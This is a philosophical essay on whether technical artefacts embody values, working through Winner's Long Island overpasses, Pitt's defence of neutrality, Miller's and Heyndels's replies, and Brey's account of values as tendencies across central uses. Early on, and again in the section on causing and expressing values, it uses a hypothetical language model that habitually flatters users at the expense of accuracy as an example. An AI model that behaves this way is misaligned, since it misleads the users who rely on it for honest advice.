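# How artefacts embody values, and whether tendencies that hold across typical use count

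## What it means for an artefact to embody a value, and the view that none does

A hammer can drive nails or kill a person. Philosophers of technology use this example to ask whether a tool can itself be good or bad, or whether only what people do with it can be. Many people assume the latter. Noam Chomsky reportedly called technology "basically neutral" and compared it to a hammer, which can be used equally well to build a house or to torture someone. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Sybren Heyndels (2023) reports the remark second-hand, along with the mathematician Hannah Fry's observation that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

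The value-neutrality thesis holds that only the uses of artefacts carry values, and that artefacts themselves do not. Students of engineering and computer science sometimes endorse it, and Heyndels notes that professionals with a technical background do too. Specialists mostly do not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the contrary view, that technology embodies values, as apparently the majority position. But those who hold the majority view have had some trouble explaining what it means for an artefact to embody a value. Someone who calls a bridge racist, for example, may be stating a fact about the bridge or speaking loosely about the people who built it.

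The same doubt arises over software. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to answer users in ordinary prose. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Suppose a model does this in a large share of its everyday conversations, although its developers never wanted it to. A defender of neutrality would criticise those conversations, and perhaps the people who trained and sold the model, but would deny that the model itself embodies a disvalue. Philip Brey's reply to the hammer example, that a design can tend towards a value across its central uses without promoting it in every use, allows the conclusion that the model does embody one.

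### Artefacts and kinds of value

An artefact is a thing that people intentionally make to serve a function. Heyndels gives these two usual marks and sets aside borderline cases, such as a beaver's dam or a path that travellers wear into the ground without meaning to. Bridges, hammers, dikes and computer programs all qualify, but whole organisations do not, even when they are full of machinery. This restriction matters because an organisation such as a transport authority consists partly of people, who already hold values, so it is easy to find values in it. It is harder for opponents of neutrality to show that a bridge by itself embodies values.

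A value is a general quality that there is reason to favour, such as safety, privacy or honesty, and a disvalue is one that there is reason to oppose. An artefact can be valuable without embodying a value. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who argue that artefacts can embody values, give the example of a rare stamp. Collectors pay a lot for the stamp, but its rarity is not one of its physical properties, because it depends on how many others exist. So although the stamp is valuable, on their account it does not embody a value by being rare.

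Van de Poel and Kroes take two further distinctions from G. E. Moore, which are independent of each other. The first is between final values, which people seek for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are means to something else. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Boaz Miller gives wisdom as an example of a final value and education as an example of an instrumental one, since people seek education largely to become wise. The second is between intrinsic values, such as wisdom, which belong to their bearers whatever scheme of evaluation anyone applies, and extrinsic values, which exist relative to such a scheme. Holiness is extrinsic, because an object that is holy in one religion may be ordinary in another, but it is also final, because within the religion it resides in the object and is not merely a means.

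Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that if artefacts embody values at all, those values must be extrinsic and final. They must be extrinsic because a made thing has no moral significance apart from people and their purposes. Miller illustrates this with a gun floating in outer space, or in the hands of aliens it cannot harm. Such a gun is neutral, or at least embodies none of the values it embodies among humans. The values must also be final because an artefact that was only a means to values located elsewhere would fit the neutrality thesis, on which every artefact is only such a means.

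Their example of an extrinsic final value is the safety of a sea dike. The dike's function is to protect people from floods, which is hard to separate from the value of safety. A knife's function of cutting, by contrast, is clearly separate from the good that someone achieves by cutting, such as feeding a hungry person. A defender of neutrality can accept that the dike matters only to people who live behind it. The disagreement is about whether the safety is in the dike itself or only in the use those people make of it.

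### The Long Island overpasses

The best-known case against neutrality is the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of road bridges on Long Island. His *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes about two hundred low overpasses there, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. On Winner's account, Robert Moses, who built New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s, wanted them low to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, would then have no way to reach the beaches, while white families with cars could drive there. Once built, the bridges would keep having this effect without anyone enforcing the policy or remembering it.

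Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges went back to that book and found that the claim about Moses's motive rests on two conversations. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. Caro reports that Moses told Shapiro to build the bridges low. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, who recalled measuring a parkway bridge almost half a century after the event and finding it eleven feet high, when he had expected fourteen. Joerges knows of no earlier source. Koppelman's recollection is evidence about the height of the bridges, from which he inferred their purpose.

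Joerges adds several facts that fit badly with the story. American parkways generally barred buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles, with the road from Washington to Mount Vernon the only apparent exception, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Civil engineers told Joerges that nobody would have paid the considerable cost of raising the bridges for traffic that was banned anyway. Long Island also had a railway from 1877 and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads, so the parkways were not the only way to the sea. Joerges proposes instead that the bridges were low because low bridges, each fitted to its surroundings, were part of a national style of landscaped road.

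None of this means that Moses was sympathetic to the poor. He vetoed a branch railway line to Jones Beach, and Joerges himself calls him a "structural racist", though Joerges applies the term to practically the whole East Coast establishment of the time. In a 1951 report, Moses wrote that the 80-cent one-way fare was a major deterrent and pushed low-income families towards overcrowded Coney Island.

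Woolgar and Cooper (1999) took a more radical line in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, published in the same issue. They called the bridge story a form of "urban legend" and denied that anyone was close to establishing what Moses intended. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) answered that he had never offered a definitive version. He wrote that he had chosen revisionist historians with care and that his own telling was contestable too. He argued that teachers should handle such parables carefully, and that Winner's claims about technical artefacts are doubtful for any artefact, whatever happened on Long Island.

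The evidence is too weak to cite the overpasses as an established case of racism by design. The general ban on buses is the strongest evidence against the story, but it does not fully refute it, because a legislature can lift a ban far more easily than it can raise two hundred bridges. Koppelman thought Moses had, for this reason, made sure that buses could never use the parkways, whatever later officials might want.

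The philosophical argument depends less on the history than one might expect because, as Heyndels points out, defenders of neutrality claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values. A possible counterexample would refute that claim, so it is enough that someone could have built such bridges for such a reason. Other cases need no archival evidence, such as the city bench with high bars between the seats that stop a homeless person from lying down. A determined defender of neutrality will say that even the bench contains only wood and metal.

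### Pitt's argument for neutrality

Joseph Pitt's chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014) is one of the few explicit philosophical defences of the thesis that no artefact embodies a value. He tells the reader to ignore the dispute over Winner's history, because his conclusion would be the same if the history were sound. Pitt is a pragmatist, which here means roughly that he sees no point in a distinction that makes no difference to how anyone acts. He understands a value as a person's or group's endorsement of some state of affairs, a preference that moves them to act. He grants that people build things with ends in mind, but denies that those ends, or the values behind them, become part of the thing.

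Miller reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. If artefacts embody values in any non-trivial sense, then it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. It is not possible to identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts embody no values, or they embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's argument depends mostly on the second step, which he supports chiefly with questions. In a passage that Miller quotes, he asks the reader to imagine a blueprint of one of the overpasses and to point to the value. The reader might point to the arrow that gives the clearance, but that number is only a distance, like the number for the depth of the roadbed. By what principle is the first number racism and the second engineering? Pitt doesn't find values in the finished road either. He sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks what colour the values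 are supposed to be and how much they weigh.

He also asks whose values an artefact would embody. Some people say the football stadium at Virginia Tech embodies values. The university's president sees it as a symbol of prestige, the players see it as a step towards a professional career, and the students see in it everything good about the place. One stadium can hardly embody all of these, and nothing in its structure favours one group's view over another's.

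Another difficulty is that an artefact's consequences can differ from those intended. If bus manufacturers had noticed the low bridges and begun to sell lower, cheaper buses, Black passengers would have reached the beach by public transport, and the racism supposedly embodied in the bridges would have had no effect. A stadium that brings a university prestige but draws money and attention away from scholarship raises a similar problem, because it is no longer clear that the value it embodies is a good one.

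Pitt's use of "trivial" in the conclusion draws on the philosopher of science Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements to decide whether to accept a hypothesis, because they must decide how bad it would be to be wrong. Miller illustrates this with a cheaper method of casting concrete ceilings. Engineers who care more about safety will demand stronger evidence before adopting it than engineers who care more about cost, and the ceiling they cast reflects that weighing. Pitt accepts this but thinks it harmless to his thesis, because every human decision involves values. If calling technology value-laden means only that, the claim is about decisions in general and not about artefacts in particular.

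### Which of Miller's replies succeed

Miller attacks both premises and the charge of triviality. Against the first premise, he distinguishes whether a value is present from whether anyone can detect it. A blind admirer of archery may be unable to recognise a good archer in front of her, but the archer's excellence does not depend on her recognising it. He adds that values in technology are often effective because people overlook them. A law that kept black New Yorkers off the beach would have met opposition, but people would see a low bridge as only a bridge.

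The distinction is correct, but as Heyndels shows, these examples do not refute the premise. The blind admirer could learn a lot about an archer from the way the archer talks, from the steadiness of the draw if she can feel it, or from the time each shot takes. Even if she could not, others can see. Read charitably, Pitt's premise requires only that somebody suitably placed can discover the value, not that everybody can. The overlooked bridge has the same weakness as a counterexample, since people can usually discover what they have overlooked. A counterexample would have to be an artefact with a value that no inquiry could reveal, and Miller does not offer one.

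He probably should not want to. He sets out to show that claims about values in technology are empirical claims with factual content, and an undetectable value would fit poorly with that aim. Opponents of neutrality lose little by accepting the first premise and disputing the second.

Miller's objection to the definition of value does more damage. If a value is an endorsement that motivates someone, then it is a state of a person, and no stadium or bridge could contain one. The neutrality thesis follows from the definition before anyone has looked at an artefact. Miller proposes instead that a value is whatever serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, and he points out that people can value things without any urge to act, as someone may value the beauty of mathematics and never attempt a proof. Heyndels doubts that the mathematical example settles much, since a defender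 could reserve the argument for values that do motivate. But he agrees that the definition begs the question, and he diagnoses the error more exactly. An endorsement is something that people do, and a value is what they endorse. Loyalty and fairness are values; somebody's approval of fairness is an event in that person's life. (He also notes that the objection really bears on the second premise, although Miller files it under the first.)

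This correction makes the question about the stadium, "Whose value is it?", much less pressing, because it has to have an answer only if values are endorsements, which must belong to someone. Safety does not belong to the engineer who designed the dike or to the farmer behind it, though both may endorse it. Miller himself answers differently, using John Searle's account of social facts. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill because people share a belief that it is, and it remains one when some individual disagrees. In the same way, a cross in a church embodies religious values whatever an eccentric visitor makes of it. This answer works for crosses and flags, whose meaning is settled, but less well for the stadium, about which there is no shared belief. Miller concedes that the stadium is less clear-cut. His better observation is that the structure limits what anyone can plausibly read into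 it; a dingy set of a dozen bleachers, for example, would not work as a symbol of prestige.

Pitt also asks to be shown the value in the blueprint, and Miller replies that sometimes one can read it there. Designers of a computer-game environment for teaching girls to program wrote autonomy and gender equity into their design documents as guiding values, and stating values in this way is part of an established method called value-sensitive design. This reply only half succeeds, because it refutes the suggestion that design papers contain only measurements, but the papers record what the designers hoped for, and Pitt has already allowed that designers have hopes. A product can fall short of its specification, and one labelled "environmentally friendly" can still pollute a good deal. Miller himself presents the documents as evidence of values in the artefact rather than as their location, so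 something else has to connect the stated aim to the artefact. He proposes a principle about physical features that an artefact needs for a value-laden function and that have no other reasonable justification.

Miller's argument is weaker for objects that express values, such as a "danger" sign. A critic will object that the warning is in the message, and that the same metal plate could carry any other message. Miller answers that no message exists without some material, and that a sign will promote safety only if its physical properties make it legible and reflective but not so bright that it distracts drivers. Heyndels is right that a defender of neutrality can accept all of this. Even if only certain materials will carry the warning, it does not follow that they are more than a means of carrying it.

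The nature of artefacts finally undermines the second premise. Pitt's questions about colour and weight assume that whatever is in a bridge must appear in a physical description of it. By that test the bridge has no function either. A physical description can include a hammer's mass and shape, but not that the hammer is for driving nails, or that a hammer with a loose head is a bad one. Heyndels, following earlier work by Kroes and Anthonie Meijers on the "dual nature" of artefacts, argues that a description which leaves out function and intention is not yet a description of an artefact. Functions can still be discovered empirically. Historians use documents and testimony to establish what someone built a structure for, as Caro and Joerges both tried to do. Biologists establish what an organ is for, though they can't observe its function the way they observe its colour or weight.

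Miller also argues that even in the natural sciences, observing something takes theory and argument. Without theoretical interpretation, J. J. Thomson's report of the electron would be little more than a curious fact about water drops near charged plates. Someone who wonders why the bench has bars and rejects the innocent reasons is also reasoning from evidence, and that reasoning is still empirical even though it includes normative concepts.

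Heyndels writes as though identifying an artefact's function also makes its values identifiable. That seems right for the sea dike or the bench, because nobody can state the function without mentioning something that people have reason to want or to oppose. It seems wrong for the hammer, because knowing that hammers are for driving nails doesn't identify a value, unless usefulness counts. So the argument shows that some artefacts can embody values, which is enough to refute the view that none can, but it leaves open which ones do. It also doesn't rule out a weaker kind of neutrality that Heyndels mentions, according to which artefacts always embody several conflicting values that cancel out, though he doubts that anyone could make sense of the sum.

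Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing to the durability of material things. Attitudes to race in America changed enormously after the 1920s, but the bridges remained. The New York subway, with its many staircases and few lifts, excludes people in wheelchairs, and correcting that now would mean digging much of it up again. Software can be just as hard to change. In 2016, control of the American nuclear arsenal still relied on computers from the 1970s and eight-inch floppy disks. Organisations hesitate to replace such systems because nobody left on the staff fully knows how they work. A remark about human decisions in general does not capture how a value judgement can go on having effects decades later, after the person who made it has died and everyone else has changed their mind.

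This is a good reason to care about the values in artefacts, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. Laws and customs also outlive their authors, as Miller partly admits, and a defender of neutrality can describe the subway as a durable obstacle without mentioning values. A more direct answer is that some artefacts embody a given value and others don't, so saying that one does is hardly a truism about human decisions. Every ceiling is equally value-laden in the trivial sense, because somebody weighed cost against safety each time. But some ceilings hold and others collapse, and saying that a particular ceiling embodies safety distinguishes it from ceilings that don't embody it.

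Miller also argues that the dispute has practical consequences, but he overreaches. He draws on Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, whose furnaces had extra chambers for speed and mixed the ashes of different victims, since there would be no funerals. Miller reasons that if such furnaces are neutral, they must have good uses as well as bad ones, and an engineer would have to weigh the two before refusing to build the furnaces. But Pitt's neutrality thesis is that objects contain no values, which implies nothing about whether their good and bad uses balance. Someone who accepts it can consistently say that every foreseeable use of a gas chamber is murder, and that this is reason enough to refuse to build one.

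Scholars still discuss Pitt's thesis. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess his exchange with the philosopher David Morrow over value-ladenness and moral responsibility.

### Embodying a value and bearing blame

Many people are suspicious of talk about values in things because of what it might imply about responsibility. Pitt fears that it gives wrongdoers an excuse, since a person who chose to shoot can blame the gun. Miller replies that the claim that artefacts are neutral provides at least as good an excuse. Arms dealers say that they merely supply neutral tools, and at Nuremberg Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as a technical man who had left politics to others. People do make both kinds of excuse, but this has little bearing on whether artefacts embody values, because people can misuse a true claim as easily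 as a false one.

The fear would be better founded if embodying a value meant being a moral agent, and some philosophers have conflated the two. Bruno Latour held that anything that makes a difference to a system is an agent, and he treated human and technological agency as symmetrical. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders dropped the requirement that a moral agent have intentions, which allowed them to count some machines as moral agents. Peter-Paul Verbeek agrees with Latour that technology alters human action but rejects the full symmetry. When someone is shot, he writes, the agency lies in the combination of person and gun, because the gun turns its holder into a potential gunman. Miller, who carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service, says it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts himself with Geoffrey Canada, who as a teenager in the South Bronx found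 that a gun gave him real power, and knew that he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it.

On the standard accounts, moral agency requires intentions, and often a capacity for moral reasoning and for responsibility as well. A dike has none of these but can still embody safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three claims that discussions of technological agency tend to blur: that a technology is value-laden, that it shapes what people do, and that it meets the criteria for moral agency. One can accept the first two and deny the third. For AI systems, the third is at least an open question. Christian List argued in 2025 that some AI systems may be best understood as having intentions, and that such systems could in principle eventually qualify as moral agents. Whether they could also bear responsibility is a further open question, according to the Stanford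 Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One can ask whether a language model embodies a disvalue without settling any of this.

Heyndels places blame with human beings. On this view, the values in artefacts come from what people intended or culpably failed to notice, so a designer who never meant to disadvantage anyone may still be at fault for not checking. In practice, it can be hard to identify who is to blame. Individual engineers often lack the freedom, knowledge or causal influence that fair blame requires, and large projects divide all three among many people. An inquiry into a badly designed dike might find no single culpable engineer among the dozens who worked on it, but the dike would be just as unsafe, and no one would hold it responsible instead.

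## Values as built-in tendencies across an artefact's central uses

The reply to Pitt shows that some artefacts can embody values, but not how to tell which ones do. In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Philip Brey (2009) proposes a causal test. If an artefact's ordinary uses regularly help or harm something that people have reason to value, the artefact embodies the corresponding value or disvalue.

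Brey attacks a slightly different neutrality thesis from Pitt's. Pitt denies that artefacts contain values, while Brey's opponents deny that artefacts have consequences of their own. They argue that people can use any artefact in many ways, each with its own consequences.

### Central and peripheral uses

People can use a hammer to drive nails, kill someone, flatten dough, hold down a pile of paper or conduct electricity, and it is hard to name an effect that all of these uses share. Brey accepts this, but he points out that it supports neutrality only if an artefact's own consequences have to appear in every use. He makes a weaker claim, that an artefact has a consequence of its own if the consequence recurs across a wide range of uses, even if some uses lack it.

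His main example is the petrol car. People use cars to commute, to drive for pleasure, to carry passengers or cargo for hire, to commit contract killings and to race. They also put cars in museums, shelter in them from the rain and build barricades out of them. No effect occurs in all eight cases. But in the first five, the engine burns petrol, emits greenhouse gases and other pollutants, and makes noise, and at least one person, the driver, moves at high speed.

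Brey needs a reason for setting the last three uses aside, since otherwise he would only be choosing the uses that suit him. He argues that driving uses are central because society accepts them, they are frequent, and they account for the continued production and use of cars. The other uses are peripheral because they depend on the central ones. If people stopped driving, there would soon be few cars left to build barricades with, but car production does not depend on people building barricades.

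The definition has two flaws, though both look repairable. Brey lists contract killing among the uses that share the effects of driving, and he calls all of these uses central, but contract killing is neither an accepted nor a frequent use of a car. He probably means that driving itself is the central use, since he adds that central uses draw on the car's capacity for driving, and driving to a killing burns petrol as any other driving does. This leaves open how finely to divide an artefact's uses, which matters a good deal when counting them.

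The other flaw is the word "accepted". Criminals write ransomware to lock a victim's files until the victim pays, a use that hardly anyone accepts. If central uses have to be accepted, ransomware has none and so could not embody a disvalue by Brey's test, which can't be what he intends. The third mark, that a use explains why people go on making the thing, correctly counts extortion as a central use of ransomware, and it seems to matter more than the other two.

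### Strong tendencies instead of necessary effects

Even with this restriction, the account may sound too deterministic, as if driving a car made pollution unavoidable. Brey considers a device called a greenbox, which captures carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide from a car's exhaust and converts them into bio-oil. A petrol car with a greenbox can be driven as usual without releasing these gases into the atmosphere.

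He answers that a built-in consequence is a strong tendency, not a necessity. It normally occurs when people use the artefact, unless the context is highly unusual or someone takes extraordinary steps to prevent it, such as fitting a greenbox. So built-in consequences are always relative to a set of typical uses and contexts, and may not occur outside it.

This relativity means that an artefact's built-in consequences can change when routine practice changes, an effect Brey does not discuss. If a law required every new car to have a greenbox, fitting one would be routine, and greenhouse emissions would no longer be a built-in consequence of new cars. That seems right. It also means that people who disagree about which precautions are extraordinary will disagree about an artefact's built-in consequences. For example, a program might share its users' data unless they change a setting three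 menus deep, which anyone could do in a minute but hardly anyone does. Since Brey asks what normally happens, what users actually do should count for more here than what they could do.

### Autonomous behaviour and a fixed context

According to Brey, the extent to which an artefact has built-in consequences depends partly on how far it can exert force or behave on its own. Mechanical and electrical devices burn fuel or emit steam without the user doing anything further, and robots and software agents can carry out complex actions. Buildings, bridges and railway tracks do not behave in this sense, but their presence limits where people can go. Simple hand tools have few effects apart from what their users do with them.

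The other factor is how fixed the context of use is. An artefact used in one kind of setting will have more predictable effects than one that people carry everywhere. Brey (2018), in *The Strategic Role of Technology in a Good Society*, uses this point to challenge the hammer example. He thinks the neutrality view works only for simple and versatile tools. A microwave oven has few uses besides heating food, so its plausible effects on society are limited too. On this view, the hammer is a poor example because it scores low on both factors, and a conclusion about hammers need not hold for more specialised machines.

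A hypothetical overpass, which Brey adapts from Winner's Long Island story, shows how a fixed context can turn a physical effect into a social one. Wherever it stands, a 180 cm high overpass stops traffic taller than that. Now suppose it crosses the main road from a city to an island, and the city's cars are generally lower than 180 cm while its buses are taller. The more specific consequence is that cars can reach the island and buses can't. Suppose also that buses are the main means of transport for the city's black residents, while most white residents own cars. The overpass then gives one racial group easy access to the island and denies it to another.

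Each step adds a fact about the surroundings, while the overpasses stay the same. The social consequence is as reliable as the correlations between height and vehicle type and between vehicle type and race. Because Brey stipulates these correlations, doubts about what Moses did and intended do not affect the example.

The example also gives Brey an answer to one of Pitt's objections. Pitt imagined manufacturers selling lower buses, so that the overpasses would no longer keep anyone from the beach. On Brey's account, the new buses would end the tendency but would not show that it had never existed. The tendency would also belong to this overpass, not to overpasses in general. Miller reports that Winner drew the same distinction between value-laden features of a type of technology and those of particular specimens only.

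A defender of neutrality may reply that if the consequence depends so heavily on the surroundings, it belongs to the whole situation. Brey addresses this objection with an example from Latour, the heavy ball that old-fashioned hotels attached to their room keys. The weight discourages guests from taking the key out, but only because they find it a nuisance in the pocket and don't usually have servants or carts to carry it. Brey grants that this effect is not an objective feature of the key, but he still attributes it to the weight, because the weight is the immediate cause of guests leaving the key behind.

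"Immediate cause" is a loose notion, but there is a better reason for the same choice. If the hotel replaced the ball with a plastic tag, it would lose the effect, even though its guests and their habits had not changed. The weight is the part of the situation that the hotel chose and can change. Similarly, the overpass's designers chose its height and could change it, at least until it was built.

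### From consequences to values

Most consequences have nothing special to do with values. To identify those that do, Brey notes that people who hold a value want the world to match it, which is usually possible only to a degree. People can be more or less free, for example, but nobody is completely free. Using an artefact can therefore help to realise a value in part, as when a program keeps its user's personal information from others. It can also hinder a value or promote a disvalue. When an artefact does one of these things systematically, in all of its central uses, Brey says it has a built-in tendency to promote or harm the value. He calls this tendency an "embedded value" for short.

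Spyware is Brey's clearest case. A program that contains spyware passes personal data to third parties whether its user is writing a letter or doing the household accounts. The program harms privacy in all its typical uses, so Brey counts this harm as an embedded disvalue. The case is clear partly because the program sends the data by itself, whatever the user is doing, and so scores high on the first of his two factors.

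The definition also covers non-moral values, such as efficiency and beauty. Brey extends it to norms, which are rules about what is forbidden, required or allowed. A browser set to refuse cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors, enforces the norm that sites should not collect information about their users, and so promotes privacy.

Applying the definition requires knowing what it takes to realise a value. Brey (2018) says that each value has satisfaction conditions, the states of the world that must hold for the value to be realised. Informational privacy, for instance, requires that people control who has access to information about them. An artefact affects a value when its effects coincide with these conditions or correlate with them, positively or negatively. But people specify the conditions differently, especially for a value like justice, so they may disagree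 about which values an artefact embodies even when they agree about everything it does.

*Disclosive Computer Ethics* (Brey 2000) had already suggested a way to limit such disagreement. An inquiry should begin with a loose, common-sense definition of the value, ask whether features of the technology tend to undermine or sustain it, and only then use a moral theory to reach a more exact verdict. A finding that search engines violate privacy is harder to dismiss when it rests on a notion of privacy that readers share than when it depends from the start on a theory they may reject. This advice is sensible for clear cases such as spyware, but it helps less when it is unclear whether the common-sense notion applies.

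The words "promote" and "harm" also imply a comparison, which Brey does not specify. A small modern car harms the environment compared with a bicycle, but it does less damage than a large old car and so may seem to help. For spyware, the obvious comparison is the same program without the hidden code. Many artefacts have several reasonable comparisons, and a claim that such an artefact embodies a value is incomplete unless it specifies which one is meant.

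### Causing a value and expressing it

Brey calls his conception of embedded values causalist because it relates values to an artefact's capacity to affect its surroundings. He contrasts it with an expressive conception, on which an artefact embodies a value by having a symbolic meaning that refers to that value. For example, a brand of computer may stand for status and success, and the characters in a computer game may reveal racial prejudice. Brey finds this conception in work by Deborah Johnson and in a chapter by Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum (2008), *Embodying Values in Technology*. Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum also aim to persuade designers to treat values such as liberty, privacy and trust as criteria for good technology, alongside efficiency and reliability.

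An artefact can embody a value in one of these senses but not the other. A computer that symbolises success need not make its owner successful. Spyware harms privacy without symbolising anything, and the program that contains it may display a reassuring padlock. The difference is easy to miss in software that produces text, because a program can express concern for its users in every reply and still tend to leave them worse informed.

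Brey allows that an artefact may help to bring about what it symbolises. A game's portrayal of women, for example, might lead players to adopt the attitudes it expresses. He leaves open how often this happens. If it happened regularly in ordinary play, the game would also embody a disvalue on the causal conception, but establishing that would take evidence about players, not just an analysis of the images.

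### How a value can enter a design unintended

The causal conception does not require anyone to have wanted the tendency. To explain where tendencies come from, Brey borrows from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 analysis of bias in computer systems. They defined a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups. They distinguished three origins of bias, and Brey thinks the classification extends easily to values in general.

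Preexisting bias comes from attitudes that existed before the system. They may belong to individuals with a large say in the design, as when a designer's racial prejudice enters software that recommends whether to grant loans. They may also belong to an organisation or to society at large, as when general assumptions about gender lead a company to make games that appeal more to boys. Designers sometimes build in such attitudes deliberately, but often they are unaware of having them.

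Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from assumptions made in engineering. For example, a screen can show only so many search results, so the ones on the first screen have an advantage. Brey cites the case of a database that matches organ donors with patients, where patients listed on the first screen do systematically better than those on later screens. Probably no one involved believed that a patient's place in the list made them more deserving of a kidney.

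Emergent bias arises when people use a system in a social context that its designers did not have in mind. A cash machine that relies heavily on written instructions may work well where it was first installed. If a bank installs the same model in a neighbourhood where most people can't read, the machine will exclude many of the people it is supposed to serve.

Brey's definition is relative to ordinary contexts of use, and this neighbourhood is the ordinary context for this particular cash machine. The machine therefore embodies a disvalue there, even if the fault may seem to lie in the neighbourhood or in the bank's decision. The same model elsewhere does not embody that disvalue. The bank could remove it by moving the machine or by changing it, for instance by adding spoken instructions.

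Of the three origins, only preexisting bias involves attitudes that someone already held, and even these often enter a design unintentionally. So an artefact can embody a disvalue even if its designers opposed it. Intention still matters in Brey's account, because designers who understand how values enter artefacts and can foresee the contexts of use well enough can try to build in the values they want.

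### Whether "all central uses" asks too much

Brey is inconsistent about how widespread a tendency has to be. He first speaks of consequences that recur in a wide range of uses, then of consequences that occur in all central uses. In his conclusion, an embedded value is a tendency that appears "across the central uses of an artifact in ordinary contexts of use". If "all" meant every occasion, the definition would contradict his reply to the charge of determinism, in which he allows exceptions. The natural reading is that the tendency has to be present in every kind of central use, though it may fail on some occasions.

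Even this is too strict for artefacts with many functions. Miller discusses a claim that the iPhone XS recognised when its owner was taking a selfie and altered the picture to look more attractive, for example by blurring wrinkles. He notes that Apple's secrecy makes it hard to know exactly what the phone did. If the claim is true, and part of the phone's processor served no other useful purpose, Miller would say that this hardware embodies social and aesthetic values. The hardware also embodies them by Brey's test, because retouching occurs in its only central use. But the phone as a whole does not, because people also use it to make calls and read maps, which involve no retouching.

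One problem with requiring a tendency to appear in every kind of central use is that a manufacturer could rid a product of an embedded disvalue by adding a popular feature that lacks the tendency. Suppose a camera secretly sends its owner's pictures to an advertiser. If the maker adds a torch that people come to use as often as the camera, the device no longer harms privacy in all of its central uses, even though it still sends the pictures to the advertiser.

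One repair is to require only that the tendency appear in a large enough share of central use. This fits Brey's word "across" but needs a threshold that he does not supply. The other is to attribute the value relative to a use, and to say that the device embodies a disvalue as a camera. The second repair is more informative, because the owner learns which use to worry about. It is less useful when someone has to judge the device as a whole, for example to decide whether a shop may sell it. That person probably has to ask how much of the device's use is affected.

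Versatile artefacts may also have conflicting tendencies. According to Brey's summary, Johnson found that the internet tends to promote democracy because its distributed structure empowers individuals, but that filtering systems could give a small group control over the flow of information. Which tendency dominates depends on how people use and develop the network. The account allows an artefact to embody both a value and an opposing disvalue, but provides no way to weigh one against the other.

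### Whether a tendency amounts to embodying a value

One can accept Brey's account of tendencies and still doubt that these tendencies are values. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject the idea of embedding values in AI. They argue that if AI systems are understood as computational artefacts, values are a different kind of entity and cannot be added to them. If AI systems are understood to include the people and institutions around them, they argue, AI and values are both partly social, but "embedding" still misdescribes their relationship.

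Brey defines an embedded value as a tendency to affect the realisation of a value, and a program can have such a tendency. The first half of this objection would be serious if he instead thought of a value as an ingredient. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues similarly that no one who rejects neutrality thinks values are literally attached to technology, and that Pitt is almost alone in reading the claim that way. On the non-literal reading, opponents of neutrality have to show that the design by itself gives good reason to expect effects that align with a value. This is close to Brey's test, except that his concerns what the artefact tends to do rather than what its design entitles people to expect.

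The reply protects the account but invites other objections. If "embedded value" is only a short name for a tendency, Pitt could accept that spyware regularly harms privacy and deny only that this puts a value in the software. Van de Poel and Kroes could also object. They require an embodied value to be final, and a tendency to harm someone's privacy looks merely instrumental, because the harm is to the person. So Brey refutes the claim that artefacts have no consequences of their own, but this alone does not refute Pitt's claim that they contain no values.

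On Brey's account, artefacts also embody a great many values. A car tends to pollute, disturb people's sleep and give its driver freedom of movement, and each of these tendencies counts as an embedded value or disvalue. Many people would hesitate to say that a car embodies pollution in the way a sea dike embodies safety, because safety is the dike's purpose, while exhaust is an unwanted by-product of driving. But by-products are often what most needs attention, and a test that ignored them would not cover the donor database.

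Brey's conception is also less purely physical than the word "causalist" suggests. It partly meets Heyndels's demand for function and intention, since an artefact's central uses depend on what people accept and on why they keep making the artefact. Brey omits only the further requirement that somebody intended the value.

Brey's strongest reason for evaluating the artefact itself is practical. Ethicists who look only at conduct tend to propose rules for users, but some problems are easier to solve by redesigning or removing the technology. A defender of neutrality can also recommend removing spyware from the program, on the ground that it makes some uses harmful. But those would include every ordinary use, from writing a letter to doing the accounts.

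## Whether a value must be intended by the designers

Designers' intentions don't matter in Brey's test, so a database that regularly puts some patients at a disadvantage embodies a disvalue even if everyone who built it meant well. It would not embody that disvalue on the main rival account, which Kroes and van de Poel present in *Can technology embody values?* (2014). They hold that an artefact embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and, as a result, the properties they gave it can contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances. Michael Klenk, a philosopher who rejects this view, calls it the "intentional history" account because it makes an artefact's value depend partly on what its creators intended.

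### An aim, an effect and the link between them

The definition requires that the designers made the artefact for the sake of the value and that using it actually promotes the value. The effect must also come from the features the designers chose for this purpose. Suppose a locksmith designs a lock to keep burglars out. Any burglar can pick it, but the bolt squeaks so loudly that it wakes the household. The lock provides some security, but only by luck, so it doesn't embody security. The definition is worded with "if", but it must also mean "only if", because its defenders use it to deny that certain artefacts embody certain values.

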